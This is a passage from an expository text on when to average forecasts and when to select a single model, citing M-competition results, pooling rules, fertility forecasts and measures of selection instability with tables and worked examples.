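| Equal average, corrected | 103 |

The correction reduced the error by 31 per cent, more than the 20 per cent by which averaging had beaten the better method. But in May, when the errors changed sign, the correction increased the miss from 3 to 13. Twelve months are too few to settle how useful it is.

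Liu and Vasnev corrected the Survey of Professional Forecasters' mean forecast for the next quarter by adding half of the last error, using data up to 2025. When they excluded the pandemic years of 2020 to 2022, the correction reduced the root mean squared error by about 15 per cent for output growth, industrial production and unemployment, but did not reduce it for consumer prices. With those years included, the correction raised the error for unemployment by 16 per cent, because it carried huge errors into the next quarter's forecast. It helped less at longer horizons and had almost no benefit four quarters ahead.

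These gains depend on an error that the forecaster would not yet know, because the official figure for the current quarter does not exist when economists fill in the survey. When the corrections used the latest error available, which is one quarter older, the best one reduced the forecast error for unemployment by 1 per cent and brought essentially no gain for the other series. Replacing the missing figure with the survey's estimate for the current quarter gave a 5 per cent reduction for unemployment and still almost nothing for the rest. The method is therefore more promising where outcomes are known before the next forecast is due, as they might be for a firm's monthly sales.

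Adding part of the last error to the average forecast can make it less accurate after a break. Liu and Vasnev simulated two forecasts whose errors were persistent for 60 periods and much less persistent for the next 60. After the change, adding half of the last error raised the average's mean squared forecast error (MSFE) by 11 per cent, and adding a fraction estimated from past errors raised it by 21 per cent. When persistence rose, the fixed fraction reduced the MSFE by 45 per cent and the estimated one by 38 per cent. The fixed fraction did better both times because the estimated one still reflected errors from before the break.

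## What happens when averaging and selection compete on real series?

Forecasters have tested averaging most extensively in the M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon started. The organisers collect many real series, hold back the latest values, and score each method on how well it predicts them. The first competition had 1,001 series, and Wang and colleagues report that the simple average beat the individual methods.

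Makridakis and Winkler (1983), in *Averages of Forecasts*, used real series to study how accuracy changes with the number of methods averaged. Armstrong gives their figures for the competition's 617 monthly series as the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the miss as a percentage of the outcome. For forecasts 18 months ahead, a typical single method had a MAPE of 45.5 per cent. Averaging two methods reduced this by a tenth, to 40.9 per cent, and averaging five reduced it by about a quarter, to roughly 34.5 per cent, but adding more methods helped little. At nine months ahead, averaging two methods reduced the MAPE by less, from 19.7 to 18.9 per cent.

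Makridakis and Winkler also found that accuracy varied less between combinations as the number of methods in them rose. The choice of methods therefore matters less in a large group. Part of this is arithmetic, because ten methods can form 45 pairs, some good and some bad, but only one group of ten.

Even in early studies, unequal weights sometimes outperformed equal ones. Winkler and Makridakis (1983) tested five ways of estimating unequal weights, and two of them gave more accurate forecasts overall than either the individual methods or the simple average.

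### Beating the typical method and beating the best one

Armstrong collected 30 comparisons between an equally weighted average and the typical error of its component forecasts. Averaging reduced the error by 12.5 per cent on average, with a range from 3 to 24 per cent. It never increased the error, which is not surprising because under most of the error measures in these studies an average cannot do worse than the mean of its components. The size of the gain is more informative, though 12.5 per cent may be a little high because, where a study made several comparisons, Armstrong used the one that best represented good practice. For example, his list includes Makridakis and Winkler's result for five methods at the longest horizon.

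A few of the studies also report each component's error, so we can compare the average with the component that turned out to be best. The table shows mean absolute errors in per cent.

| Forecasts | Mean of the components | Best component | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| US business investment, 1949–54 (two surveys) | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Attendance at arts events (a model and the managers) | 33.0 | 31.2 | 28.9 |
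| UK economy, 1961 (a model and an extrapolation) | 5.65 | 5.05 | 5.08 |
| US plant and equipment spending, 1970–80 (three surveys) | 2.55 | 1.9 | about 2.0 |

The average beat the best component in the first two cases and narrowly lost to it in the other two. Each comparison covers only 6 to 20 forecasts, so none is strong evidence. In the last case, a forecaster might well have picked the best survey in advance, because it covered 13,000 firms and the other two covered fewer than 1,000 each.

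Armstrong also describes a study by Meade and Islam, who applied seven models for forecasting technological change to 47 data sets. The combined forecast was more accurate than the forecast from the best-fitting model 77 per cent of the time. But fit within the sample is a weak basis for selecting a model, and a rule that penalised extra coefficients might have done better.

How much averaging improves accuracy depends on how different the component forecasts are. In a study of quarterly earnings at 96 firms, Lobo and Nair used two sets of analysts' forecasts and two statistical extrapolations. Averaging the two sets of analysts' forecasts reduced the MAPE by 0.6 per cent, and averaging the two extrapolations reduced it by 2.1 per cent. Averaging one set of analysts' forecasts with one extrapolation reduced it by 5.2 per cent.

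A large gain from averaging does not mean that the average is accurate, however. In the second M competition, five experts and three versions of exponential smoothing forecast the same 23 monthly series. (Exponential smoothing forecasts from past values, giving the most weight to recent ones.) Averaging the experts' forecasts cut their MAPE by 19 per cent, from 16.5 to 13.4. Averaging the smoothing forecasts cut theirs by only 4 per cent, from 12.2 to 11.7. Yet a typical smoothing method was more accurate than the average of the five experts.

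Armstrong expects averaging to help most at long horizons, where uncertainty is greatest. Makridakis and Winkler's figures support this, but Lobo's study of 205 firms supports it only if the gain is measured in percentage points. Averaging reduced the MAPE by 2.2 points one quarter ahead and by 4.5 points four quarters ahead. As a share of the original error, the gain fell from 15 to 12 per cent.

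### Choosing before the event and after it

*To combine or not to combine* (Hibon and Evgeniou, 2005) used all 3,003 series from the third competition, M3, to separate two questions that earlier studies had often treated as one.

They first chose the winners in hindsight, using the values that the forecasters had been trying to predict. Averaged across the series, the best single methods were as accurate as the best combinations. This is a rather poor result for averaging, because there are many more combinations than methods, so combinations have many more chances to do best by luck. Ten methods, for example, can form 1,013 groups of two or more.

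Hibon and Evgeniou then used a simple criterion to choose in advance among single methods and among combinations. The chosen combinations were significantly more accurate than the chosen methods, and their accuracy varied less. They conclude that the advantage of combining is lower risk, not that the best combination is better than the best single method.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose three methods have errors of 10, 13 and 16, and the three possible pairs have errors of 10, 11 and 12. The best method and the best pair are equally good. Suppose also that a selection rule finds the best option half the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. Its expected error is 12.25 if it chooses among single methods and 10.75 if it chooses among pairs. The rule picks the wrong option equally often in both cases, but picking the wrong pair adds less error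 on average than picking the wrong method.

The forecaster in Hibon and Evgeniou's study still has to choose, but among combinations of methods instead of individual methods. Their result therefore does not show that averaging every available method is safer than selecting one.

The organisers of the M3 competition concluded that a combination of methods was more accurate than the methods in it. Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005) tested this conclusion statistically in *The M3 Competition* and found that it "was not proven", although some methods in the competition were significantly better than others.

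### How selection rules did on the M3 series

A forecaster with thousands of series can use one method for all of them or select a method for each. *Combining and Pooling Forecasts Based on Selection Criteria* (Barrow, Kourentzes and Petropoulos) cites estimates from *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series* (Fildes and Petropoulos, 2014) that finding the right model for each series could improve accuracy by 20 to 30 per cent in some cases. But in practice, selecting a model for each series often does no better than using a single method for all of them.

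Part of the difficulty is that different selection rules can select different models. Barrow and colleagues compared AIC and BIC on the M3 series. Within the exponential smoothing family, the two rules selected the same model for 86.5 per cent of the yearly series but only 57.1 per cent of the monthly ones. Within the ARIMA family, which extends autoregressions to include past forecast errors, the figures were 79.1 per cent for yearly series and 38.7 per cent for monthly ones.

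The next table gives the mean percentage errors for two selection rules and two ways of averaging. The last row weights each group by its number of series.

| M3 series | Selection by AIC | Selection by BIC | Equal weights | AIC weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 645 yearly | 18.86 | 17.86 | 16.65 | 17.59 |
| 756 quarterly | 9.89 | 9.77 | 9.64 | 9.59 |
| 1,428 monthly | 14.38 | 14.29 | 15.20 | 14.06 |
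| 174 other | 4.28 | 4.37 | 4.38 | 4.29 |
| All 3,003 | 13.63 | 13.34 | 13.48 | 13.13 |

For yearly series, equal weights gave 12 per cent less error than AIC selection and 7 per cent less than BIC selection. For monthly series, they did about 6 per cent worse than either rule. Over the whole competition, equal weights beat one selection rule and lost to the other. AIC weights beat both rules in every group except the last, where AIC selection was ahead by 0.01.

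Barrow and colleagues conclude that combining everything is always better than selecting. Apart from that one tiny exception, their figures support this for AIC weights, but not for equal weights. The length of the series probably explains some of the difference. The yearly series had at most 41 observations, which is very little data for selecting a model, while the monthly series had up to 126. Monthly series can also be seasonal, so more models are plausible for them, and many of those will suit any particular series badly.

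The yearly results also suggest that averaging mainly prevented large errors. Compared with AIC selection, equal weights reduced the mean error by 12 per cent but the median error by only 5 per cent, from 9.68 to 9.20. A few very bad forecasts raise the mean more than the median, and those are the forecasts that someone hedging against a wrong choice most wants to avoid.

### Averaging only the better forecasts

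If bad models spoil an equal average, the obvious remedy is to remove them before averaging. Forecasters call this pooling, though it differs from the optimal prediction pools described earlier. Wang and colleagues sum up the case for using a subset as "many could be better than all". Selecting one model and averaging every model are the smallest and largest possible pools.

Kourentzes, Barrow and Petropoulos (2018), in *Another look at forecast selection and combination*, tested pools of different sizes on 2,426 series from four sources:

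- 1,020 monthly series from M3
- 323 monthly series on US inventories
- weekly sales of 229 household and personal care products from a British manufacturer
- daily sales of 854 items from an American supermarket chain.

They fitted each series with 30 exponential smoothing models, which differ in how they treat trend, seasonality and random error. They then forecast up to 18 periods ahead from 19 successive starting points, refitting the models each time.

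One of their pooling rules keeps the best quarter or the best half of the models. The cut-off is arbitrary, so they also propose a rule called forecast islands, which looks for a gap in the scores:

1. Score every model with AICc (AIC corrected for small samples) or cross-validation, and order the models from best to worst.
2. Calculate how much the score worsens from each model to the next.
3. Keep adding models until one of these steps is unusually large. The threshold is the usual boxplot rule for outliers, which is the third quartile of the steps so far plus 1.5 times the distance between the first and third quartiles.

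Suppose the five best models have scores of 100, 101, 101.5, 103 and 110, where lower is better. The steps from each score to the next are 1, 0.5, 1.5 and 7, and the first model counts as a step of 0. The lower and upper quartiles of these five steps are 0.5 and 1.5, so the threshold is 3. Only the last step exceeds it, so the pool consists of the first four models.

For each series, Kourentzes and colleagues divided each method's mean absolute error by that of the model AICc selected, then took the geometric mean over all series. A figure below 1 means the method was more accurate on average than AICc selection. In the table, validation scores come from 36 periods before the test period, and each model's validation weight is inversely proportional to its mean squared error in those periods.

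| Method | M3 monthly | US inventories | Manufacturer | Supermarket | All series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select the model with the best validation score | 0.991 | 1.016 | 1.009 | 1.019 | 1.006 |
| All 30 models, equal weights | 1.033 | 1.077 | 1.019 | 1.041 | 1.040 |
| All 30 models, AICc weights | 0.981 | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.987 |
| All 30 models, validation weights | 0.955 | 1.020 | 1.002 | 1.021 | 0.991 |
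| Best quarter, validation weights | 0.966 | 0.991 | 1.002 | 0.994 | 0.983 |
| Forecast islands, validation weights | 0.967 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 1.005 | 0.987 |

The equal average of all 30 models did worse than AICc selection on all four data sets, by 2 to 8 per cent. Kourentzes and colleagues had expected this because the 30 models produce such varied forecasts. A seasonal model is of little use for a series with no seasonal pattern, but the equal average includes it anyway. They point out that no set of weights can make the forecast appropriate if every candidate is seasonal and the series is not.

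Pooling removes most of this problem. Combining the best quarter of the models gave an error 5.5 per cent lower than the equal average of all 30, 2.3 per cent lower than the single model with the best validation score, and 0.8 per cent lower than applying the validation weights to all 30. The error was also 1.7 per cent lower than with AICc selection, the strongest selection rule, although AICc selection did very slightly better on the manufacturer's sales.

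On the M3 series, averaging all 30 models with validation weights was more accurate than using any of the pools. With AICc weights, pooling made almost no difference on any data set, because they already give unsuitable models almost no weight. Forecasters who use AICc weights therefore have little reason to pool, but AICc can only compare models that share a likelihood and a data set. Validation scores also work for expert judgement or a mixture of unrelated methods.

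These gains are averages over many series, and the ranking of methods on any one series was largely unpredictable. Kourentzes and colleagues ranked seven approaches on each series, so equally good approaches would each have a mean rank of 4. Among the approaches using validation scores, averaging the best quarter of models had a mean rank of 3.65, averaging all models 4.04 and selecting one model 4.26. The differences are statistically significant, but averaging the best quarter was often not the most accurate choice.

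Kourentzes and colleagues also tested Elliott's method, which looks for the subset of models whose equal average had the lowest past error. It had done respectably with small groups of survey forecasters, but with 30 models it was 1.7 per cent less accurate than AICc selection. Thirty models have more than a billion possible subsets, so they had to search a random sample. With so many subsets to compare, the one with the lowest past error may have been mostly lucky.

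The earlier results on the whole of M3 also favour pooling. Barrow and colleagues formed forecast islands with information criteria and weighted the models in each pool equally, which gave a mean error of 16.86 per cent for yearly series and 14.13 per cent for monthly ones. The pool kept nearly all of the equal average's advantage on yearly series and avoided its loss on monthly ones. Its error over all 3,003 series works out at 12.96 per cent, lower than that of any of the four methods in the previous table.

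Two other studies support small pools. *An Empirical Evaluation of Alternative Forecasting Combinations* compared several ways of combining ten simple models, and its results support keeping the best three to five and weighting them by the inverse of their mean squared errors. Using the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, Diebold and Shin found that the best weighting in hindsight discarded the vast majority of forecasters and averaged the rest. They then designed methods that average a small subset directly, with no penalty parameter to tune. These methods beat both the mean and the median of the whole survey and were about as accurate as the best forecaster in hindsight.

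### The M4 competition

The fourth competition was much larger, with 61 methods and 100,000 series (*The M4 Competition*). The University of Nicosia reports in *The M Competitions and Their Far-Reaching Contributions to the Theory and Practice* that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical approaches. Simple combinations also did well. Wang and colleagues note that an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly series and the median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts.

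This shows that combined forecasts can be very good, but it is weaker evidence that averaging made them good. Different teams entered different methods, so the ranking does not compare each combination with its own components or with a model selected from them. The number of combinations near the top is also hard to interpret without knowing how many finished near the bottom.

The winner was a hybrid method by Slawek Smyl with both statistical and machine learning features. It was close to 10 per cent more accurate than the benchmark combination, measured by the symmetric MAPE, which divides each error by the average size of the forecast and the outcome. That gain is larger than most of those from replacing selection with averaging on the M3 series, though the error measures differ. Forecasters who can build a substantially better model may therefore gain more by building it than by averaging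 the models they already have.

### Fertility rates up to twenty years ahead

Population forecasters need to look much further ahead than most businesses do. Shang and Booth (2020, *Synergy in fertility forecasting*) compared averaging with six individual models on birth rates for women of each age from 15 to 49 in 17 countries. Three of the models forecast the rates for all ages together. The other three forecast each age separately, using a random walk (which predicts no change), a random walk with a trend, or an ARIMA model.

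The weights were estimated from forecasts of the years 1972 to 1991, and the averages were tested on 1992 to 2011. The table shows mean absolute errors in births per 100 women. The best and worst models are those with the lowest and highest error at each horizon, which can be known only afterwards. The last row uses each model's median error over the 20 horizons.

| Years ahead | Best single model | Worst single model | Equal weights | BIC weights |
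|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 1.19 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 1.88 | 2.05 |
| Median of all 20 horizons | 1.00 | 1.24 | 0.96 | 1.10 |

The equal average had a median error 4 per cent lower than the best model's and 23 per cent lower than the worst model's. A forecaster who picked one of the six models at random would have expected an error of about 1.08, and the average's error was 11 per cent lower than that. At horizons of up to seven years, the average did slightly worse than the best model at four and tied with it at three. From eight years onwards it beat the best model at every horizon, even though the best model was not always the same one.

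Shang and Booth suggest that the effects of misspecification build up as a model forecasts further ahead, and that averaging several models offsets these effects. This seems plausible, but there is little evidence at the longest horizons. The test period allows 20 one-year-ahead forecasts for each country but only one 20-year-ahead forecast. Birth rates in different countries also tend to move together, so the 17 countries provide less evidence than 17 independent series would.

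The choice of weights also mattered. Weights inversely proportional to past forecast errors gave the same median error as equal weights, which is unsurprising when the models are about equally accurate. In England and Wales, for example, the weights for point forecasts all fell between 0.15 and 0.23. Weights based on BIC did 10 per cent worse than the best single model. Shang and Booth attribute this to BIC measuring fit to past data, which is a poor guide to forecast accuracy. The errors with BIC weights were close to those of the plain random walk at most horizons, so that model may have received most of the weight.

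They also tried a "model confidence set", which repeatedly tests whether the remaining models are equally accurate and removes the worst if they are not, then averages the rest. Its median error was 1.07, about the same as for a blind choice. Shang and Booth think a stricter confidence level would have selected more accurate models. Removing models made the average worse here, probably because none of the six was bad enough to do much harm.

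The results for forecast intervals are less favourable to averaging. Shang and Booth used a score that penalises both wide intervals and outcomes outside them, so lower scores are better. One year ahead, the equal average scored 1.25, worse than all six models, which scored between 0.80 and 0.90. It was also worse than all six two years ahead. The guarantee that an average cannot do worse than a random choice does not apply here, because Shang and Booth calculated a new interval instead of averaging the models' intervals. Their formula adds the disagreement between the models to the models' individual variances, which may have made the intervals too wide at short horizons. From seven years ahead, the equal average scored better than all six models at every horizon except 18 and 20 years.

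### Hospitals, rivers and stockrooms

Armstrong's review includes smaller tests in other fields, most of which compare the average only with a typical component. Winkler and Poses studied physicians' survival estimates for 231 intensive care patients. They averaged the estimates within each of four groups of doctors, from interns to senior physicians, and then averaged the four groups. The second step reduced the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, by 12 per cent compared with using one group.

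Shamseldin and colleagues averaged five models' forecasts of peak river flows in 11 areas of eight countries. Equal weights reduced the MAPE from 37.1 to 33.6 per cent, a cut of about 9 per cent, while weights based on past accuracy cut it by about 15 per cent. The researchers had only five to eight years of data to fit the models and two years to test them, so it is surprising that the estimated weights were reliable enough to help.

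When Sanders and Ritzman forecast daily shipments at a public warehouse, averaging reduced the MAPE by 10.4 per cent for the 11 most variable series and by 20.6 per cent for the 11 most stable ones. They had expected it to help most with the least predictable series. One possible reason for the result is that more of the error in the variable series was unpredictable noise, which averaging cannot remove.

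Firms hold safety stock in case demand exceeds the forecast, so avoiding large forecast errors can let them hold less. Chan, Kingsman and Wong forecast monthly demand for ten printed forms at a bank in Hong Kong. The bank could have held 10 per cent less safety stock without running out more often if it had averaged four extrapolation methods instead of relying on one form of exponential smoothing.

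## How can a forecaster tell when to average and when to select?

Averaging beat selection on some real series and lost on others. One useful sign of which is likely to work better is how easily the selected model changes. *Performance Assessment of High-dimensional Variable Identification* (2017) notes that removing a few observations, or adding slight noise to the data, can lead a selection rule to choose very different variables, a problem called selection instability. An unstable rule's choice depends largely on chance, and averaging helps most when that choice is close to random.

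A forecaster could check for instability by repeating the selection at each of, say, the last twenty dates and measuring how far the forecast moves when the chosen model changes. This is more informative than counting how often the choice changes, because an AR(2) and an AR(3), for example, may give nearly the same forecast, and then switching between them does little harm.

### Measuring instability

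Yuan and Yang (2005), in *Combining linear regression models*, proposed such a measure, called perturbation instability in estimation (PIE). The calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Select a model and record its fitted values.
2. Add random noise to every outcome. Its standard deviation is a fraction ρ of the estimated noise already in the data.
3. Select again on the altered data and record the new fitted values. Calculate the root mean squared change in them, divided by the standard deviation of the original noise.
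4. Repeat this many times for several values of ρ, such as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and average the results for each. PIE is the rate at which the change grows with ρ.

Suppose a forecaster is deciding whether to add one term to a regression. The Mallows criterion keeps the term if its estimated coefficient is more than about 1.41 standard errors from zero. Noise with ρ = 0.2 typically moves the estimate by 0.2 standard errors. The table shows the typical change in the coefficient the forecaster ends up using, also in standard errors.

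| Original estimate | Change under selection | Change under Mallows averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 1.45 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

In the middle row, the added noise pushes the estimate below the threshold about 43 per cent of the time. Selection then drops the coefficient entirely, while averaging only reduces its weight. In the other two rows, the estimate is far from the threshold, so selection is stable and averaging is no more stable.

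Yuan and Yang found that selection can have a large PIE, and that averaging reduces it substantially in those cases. In their simulations and real examples, averaging gave better estimates when selection was very unstable. They also proposed a rule of thumb, and Yip, Lim and Duan (2018), in *Difference or not to difference an integrated time series*, give its cut-off as 0.5. Averaging is preferable above the cut-off, and a good selection method is likely to do better below it. Even a fixed model's estimates change a little when the data change. With k coefficients and n observations, its PIE is roughly √(k/n), or 0.2 for 4 coefficients and 100 observations, so a PIE of 0.5 is large for a small model.

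According to Cui and Yang, simulations that Yang published in 2003 also linked the benefits of averaging to greater uncertainty about which model to choose. Another of Yang's papers, *Combining time series models for forecasting* (2004), describes selection among ARIMA models as often unstable, which can make the forecasts needlessly variable. It proposes AFTER, which updates the weights after every observation, as an alternative.

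The 0.5 cut-off comes from ordinary regressions and may not apply to time series. In an autoregression, past outcomes are also the explanatory variables, so the forecaster has to decide whether to add noise to them in both roles.

Yip and colleagues tried a version of the measure on quarterly GDP growth in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and China. For each country, they ran four tests of five quarters each between 1999 and 2005. They used Mallows weights to average two forecasts, one from a model of the original series and one from a model of its changes, and compared this average with three single models.

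| Single model | Tests won by the single model | Tests won by the average |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 15 | 1 |
| Moving-average model | 3 | 13 |
| ARFIMA, a model with long memory | 3 | 13 |

The instability measure was between 0.98 and 1.32 in these tests, so a forecaster using a cut-off of 0.5 would have averaged every time. Averaging would have been the wrong choice for anyone who could have used the autoregression. Yip and colleagues calculated the measure for a single coefficient, however, so their values may not be comparable with Yuan and Yang's.

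They suggest a cut-off of 1.25 for autoregressions instead, but their own results don't support it. The measure was above 1.25 in all four of Thailand's tests, and the autoregression won all four. Averaging beat the autoregression only in China, where the measure was 1.01. With only five quarters for judging the forecasts, these results are weak evidence against the measure, but they give no reason to trust a particular cut-off.

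The average also did badly after the Asian financial crisis. For the five quarters from the start of 1999, its MSFE for Malaysia was 332, against 20 for the autoregression. The moving-average and ARFIMA models beat the average only in this period. A forecaster cannot foresee a break like this by measuring instability in past data.

### Estimating the possible gain

PIE measures how unstable selection is, but not how much averaging could improve the forecast. Cui and Yang estimate that improvement as the percentage by which the best average's risk is below the best single model's. Their method is for nested regressions, and the forecaster must fix the order of the terms beforehand.

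The method starts with each term's F-statistic, F, calculated as in the earlier example of Mallows weights. A single model's score is then

2 × (terms included) + (sum of F over the omitted terms) − (total number of terms).

For any model chosen in advance, this score on average equals the model's risk, in multiples of the noise level. A weighted average of models has a similar score. Each term contributes (1 − g)²F + 2g − 1 to it, where g is the total weight on the models that include that term. The forecaster finds the lowest score among the single models and the lowest among the averages. The estimated gain is the percentage difference between these two scores.

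In the earlier example of six terms, the five after the first have strengths of 100, 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.01. If every F equalled its average, which is one more than the strength, the estimated gain would be 18 per cent, the correct figure. But if the values of F in a particular sample were 90, 6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the best single model would score 0.30 and the best average 0.12, so the estimated gain would be 59 per cent. The true gain with six terms can't exceed 42 per cent.

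Cui and Yang prove that such errors disappear in large samples under certain conditions. One is that the best single model's risk, measured in multiples of the noise level, keeps growing as data accumulate. This excludes any process that a short, fixed list of terms describes completely. Another is that the number of candidate models must not grow too fast relative to that risk.

For smaller samples they provide a confidence interval. They calculate upper and lower limits for the total strength of the terms from each position onwards, then use these limits to bound the gain. If the noise is normal, a 95 per cent interval contains the true gain at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever the sample size. An interval wholly above zero is evidence that the best average has a lower risk than the best single model. A real gain can be hard to detect, so an interval that includes zero leaves the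 question open.

### How well the estimate works

Cui and Yang tested both methods on simulated data with 200 to 100,000 observations, using 500 datasets for each setting. The estimate generally became more accurate as the sample grew, and using an estimated noise variance instead of the true one made little difference. The intervals contained the true gain more often than the nominal 95 per cent.

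But some of the intervals were too wide to be useful. In one setting, a group of strong terms came first, followed by a group of about the same size with three useless terms before each useful one. The best average's risk was about 25 per cent lower than the best single model's, but even in the largest samples the interval covered most of the possible range from 0 to 50 per cent. The intervals narrowed with more data when the strengths declined smoothly along the list, and they were narrower still when the same strengths came in random order.

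Cui and Yang also extend their result on tied models to models that are nearly tied. Suppose the smallest and largest models whose risks are within a fraction ε of the lowest differ by d terms. If the lowest risk is s times the noise level, the gain is at least

d/(2s) − ε.

For example, if the lowest risk is 40 and models with 10 and 30 terms are both within 5 per cent of it, the gain is at least 20/80 − 0.05, or 20 per cent. This calculation is helpful, but the forecaster has to know which models are nearly tied. In the simulations, Cui and Yang tried to identify every model within 5 per cent of the best, but in two of the three settings they describe in detail, they could not confirm any model at 95 per cent confidence.

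They then applied the estimate to the prices of 53,576 diamonds. The largest regression had 24 terms, covering weight, dimensions, cut, colour and clarity. They used a separate part of the data to rank the variables by their correlation with the logarithm of price, and another part to test the predictions. They fitted the models to samples of 500 to 25,000 diamonds, drawing 500 samples of each size.

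The estimated gain fell steadily as the samples grew, and so did the actual advantage of Mallows averaging over selection by the Mallows criterion. The estimate therefore changed in the right direction, at least for this list of models. Averaging had the lower mean error at every sample size, but the difference was negligible in the largest samples. A forecaster with 25,000 observations and 24 candidate models could have selected one with almost no loss of accuracy.

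Diamond prices are an easier case than most economic series. For a time series, the estimate is at best a rough guide, because the theory assumes that errors are independent and have equal variance, while forecast errors often persist and are larger in volatile periods. The theory also treats the explanatory variables as fixed, but past values of the series are random. And if the forecaster has to estimate the noise variance, the interval's guarantee requires the largest model to include everything that matters, so it does not cover the case in which every candidate is wrong.

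### Matching the best model or beating it

Nested models can't have biases in opposite directions, so this estimate can't identify cases where the models omit different things and averaging therefore works especially well. In those cases, the forecaster needs to know which of Qian and colleagues' two aims is realistic: matching the best candidate or improving on it. In 2021 they proposed AI-AFTER, a procedure that uses past forecasts to assess which aim is realistic and combines the forecasts accordingly. It develops their earlier suggestion of using AFTER to combine several kinds of average.

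With only two models, a forecaster can test whether averaging would help by regressing the better model's past errors (outcome minus forecast) on the gap between the two forecasts (the other model's minus the better model's). The slope estimates the best weight on the other model. An average can beat the better model if that weight is positive, but can at most match it if the weight is zero.

In the earlier example with error variances of 1 and 1.5 and a covariance of 0.5, the best weight on the worse model is 1/3, which reduces the error variance by 17 per cent. If the errors are normal and independent over time, a forecaster with about 20 past forecasts has an even chance of detecting this improvement in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. If the best weight were only 0.1 and the gap between the two forecasts had the same variance, the forecaster would need about 250 past forecasts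 for the same chance. But averaging could then reduce the error variance by only 1.5 per cent, so failing to detect the improvement would matter little.

This test only checks whether any average can beat the better model. Establishing whether estimated weights beat equal ones takes far more data. The test also assumes that no later shift will favour the other model.

A forecaster can also combine averaging and selection instead of choosing between them. *When and when not to use optimal model averaging* (Schomaker and Heumann, 2018) describes "super learning", which treats whole forecasting methods as candidates. These might include a regression with every variable and Mallows averaging, and the forecaster could add a selection rule. Cross-validation then finds the weights that give the combination the lowest error. In large samples the combination does at least as well as the best method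 in it. In small samples the weights have the usual estimation errors. For a time series, the cross-validation must not use future data to predict the past.

### When one model is clearly ahead

Selecting a model makes most sense when the choice is easy, as when a term is far stronger than the noise. Selection then beats Mallows averaging slightly. For a term with a strength of 25, the risk is about 1.00 times the noise level with selection and 1.14 times with averaging. At a strength of 100, averaging's risk falls to about 1.03, so the difference shrinks as data accumulate.

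Averaging gains more than this when the choice is hard, so a forecaster who can't tell whether the choice is easy should probably use estimated weights.

Equal weights can increase risk much more, especially if most of the candidates are poor in the same way. Suppose nine of ten models omit the same variable, which adds 1 to each model's risk, and the tenth includes it. The equal average omits nine-tenths of the variable's effect, so its added risk is 0.9², or 0.81. A selection rule has a lower added risk if it picks the tenth model more than 19 per cent of the time, and even a mediocre rule probably would when the models differ this much.

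Removing the worst models before averaging saves computing time and can make the estimates more accurate. Yuan and Yang's method, adaptive regression by mixing with model screening (ARMS), does this. When selection was very unstable, ARMS beat a form of Bayesian averaging in most of their simulations. Screening is also a form of selection, but it only has to keep the good models, which is easier than finding the best one.

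### Selecting variables when the process may shift

Forecasters can also make selection less risky by not requiring too much evidence to include a variable. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, recommend keeping a variable if its noncentrality is above 1. A single variable's noncentrality is roughly its expected t-statistic. Its square is the term's strength, so this threshold is the same as the one for the best single model in a stable nested regression. Castle and colleagues find that it still applies when there are structural breaks.

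Nobody knows the true noncentrality, so forecasters have to test each variable. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, they would keep a variable with a noncentrality of 2 only about half the time. At 16 per cent, roughly the level AIC implies for one extra coefficient, they would keep it 72 per cent of the time. The table shows results from *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, given as MSFE relative to always including the variable. The results are for a regression with 50 observations and assume that the forecaster knows the variable's future value.

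| Noncentrality of the variable | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift, variable always omitted | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| No shift, tested at 16 per cent | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Variable shifts, always omitted | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.93 | 3.45 | 5.58 |
| Variable shifts, tested at 16 per cent | 0.76 | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.14 | 1.02 |

Without a shift, testing is at most 2 per cent worse than always including the variable. A shift makes mistakes much more harmful, but the break-even point stays close to 1. Testing does worst at a noncentrality of 2, because the variable matters but the test still drops it about a quarter of the time. Averaging the two models would also help most in close decisions like this one.

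If the shift comes after the forecast date and the forecaster must also predict the variable, selection makes almost no difference, because the shift accounts for most of the error whichever model they choose.

Irrelevant variables can also make forecasts worse. In one set of simulations, the only variables that shifted were ones that had no effect on the outcome. The MSFE was 1.15 for a simple autoregression, 3.19 for a selected model and 6.71 for a model with every variable, even though the forecaster knew the variables' future values. Small estimation errors in the coefficients became large forecast errors once the variables moved. An average that gave substantial weight to the largest model would have kept part of this error, which is a good reason to remove variables with no plausible effect before averaging.

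### When someone needs to understand the model

Some forecasters need a single equation because they have to explain their forecast. A central bank, for example, might want to tell the public how much of its inflation forecast comes from energy prices. An average of linear models also has a coefficient on energy prices, but that coefficient is hard to interpret, like the averaged price coefficient in the earlier sales example.

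Schomaker and Heumann point out that after selection, the estimated coefficients are often biased and their standard errors too small, because they do not account for uncertainty about which model to use. If a few more months of data would change the selected variables, a confident explanation based on them is misleading. The forecaster may be better off showing several good models and how their forecasts differ.

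Schomaker and Heumann also argue that people confuse two kinds of averaging. People often use the older kind, such as AIC weighting, to get more realistic standard errors, since it adds the disagreement between the models to the uncertainty within each one. Mallows and jackknife weights are meant to make predictions accurate, and they do not automatically give valid standard errors for the coefficients. Schomaker and Heumann therefore recommend these weights mainly for forecasting and machine learning, and within some methods for estimating causal effects. Someone who mainly wants to know whether energy prices affect inflation should not choose them just because they forecast well.
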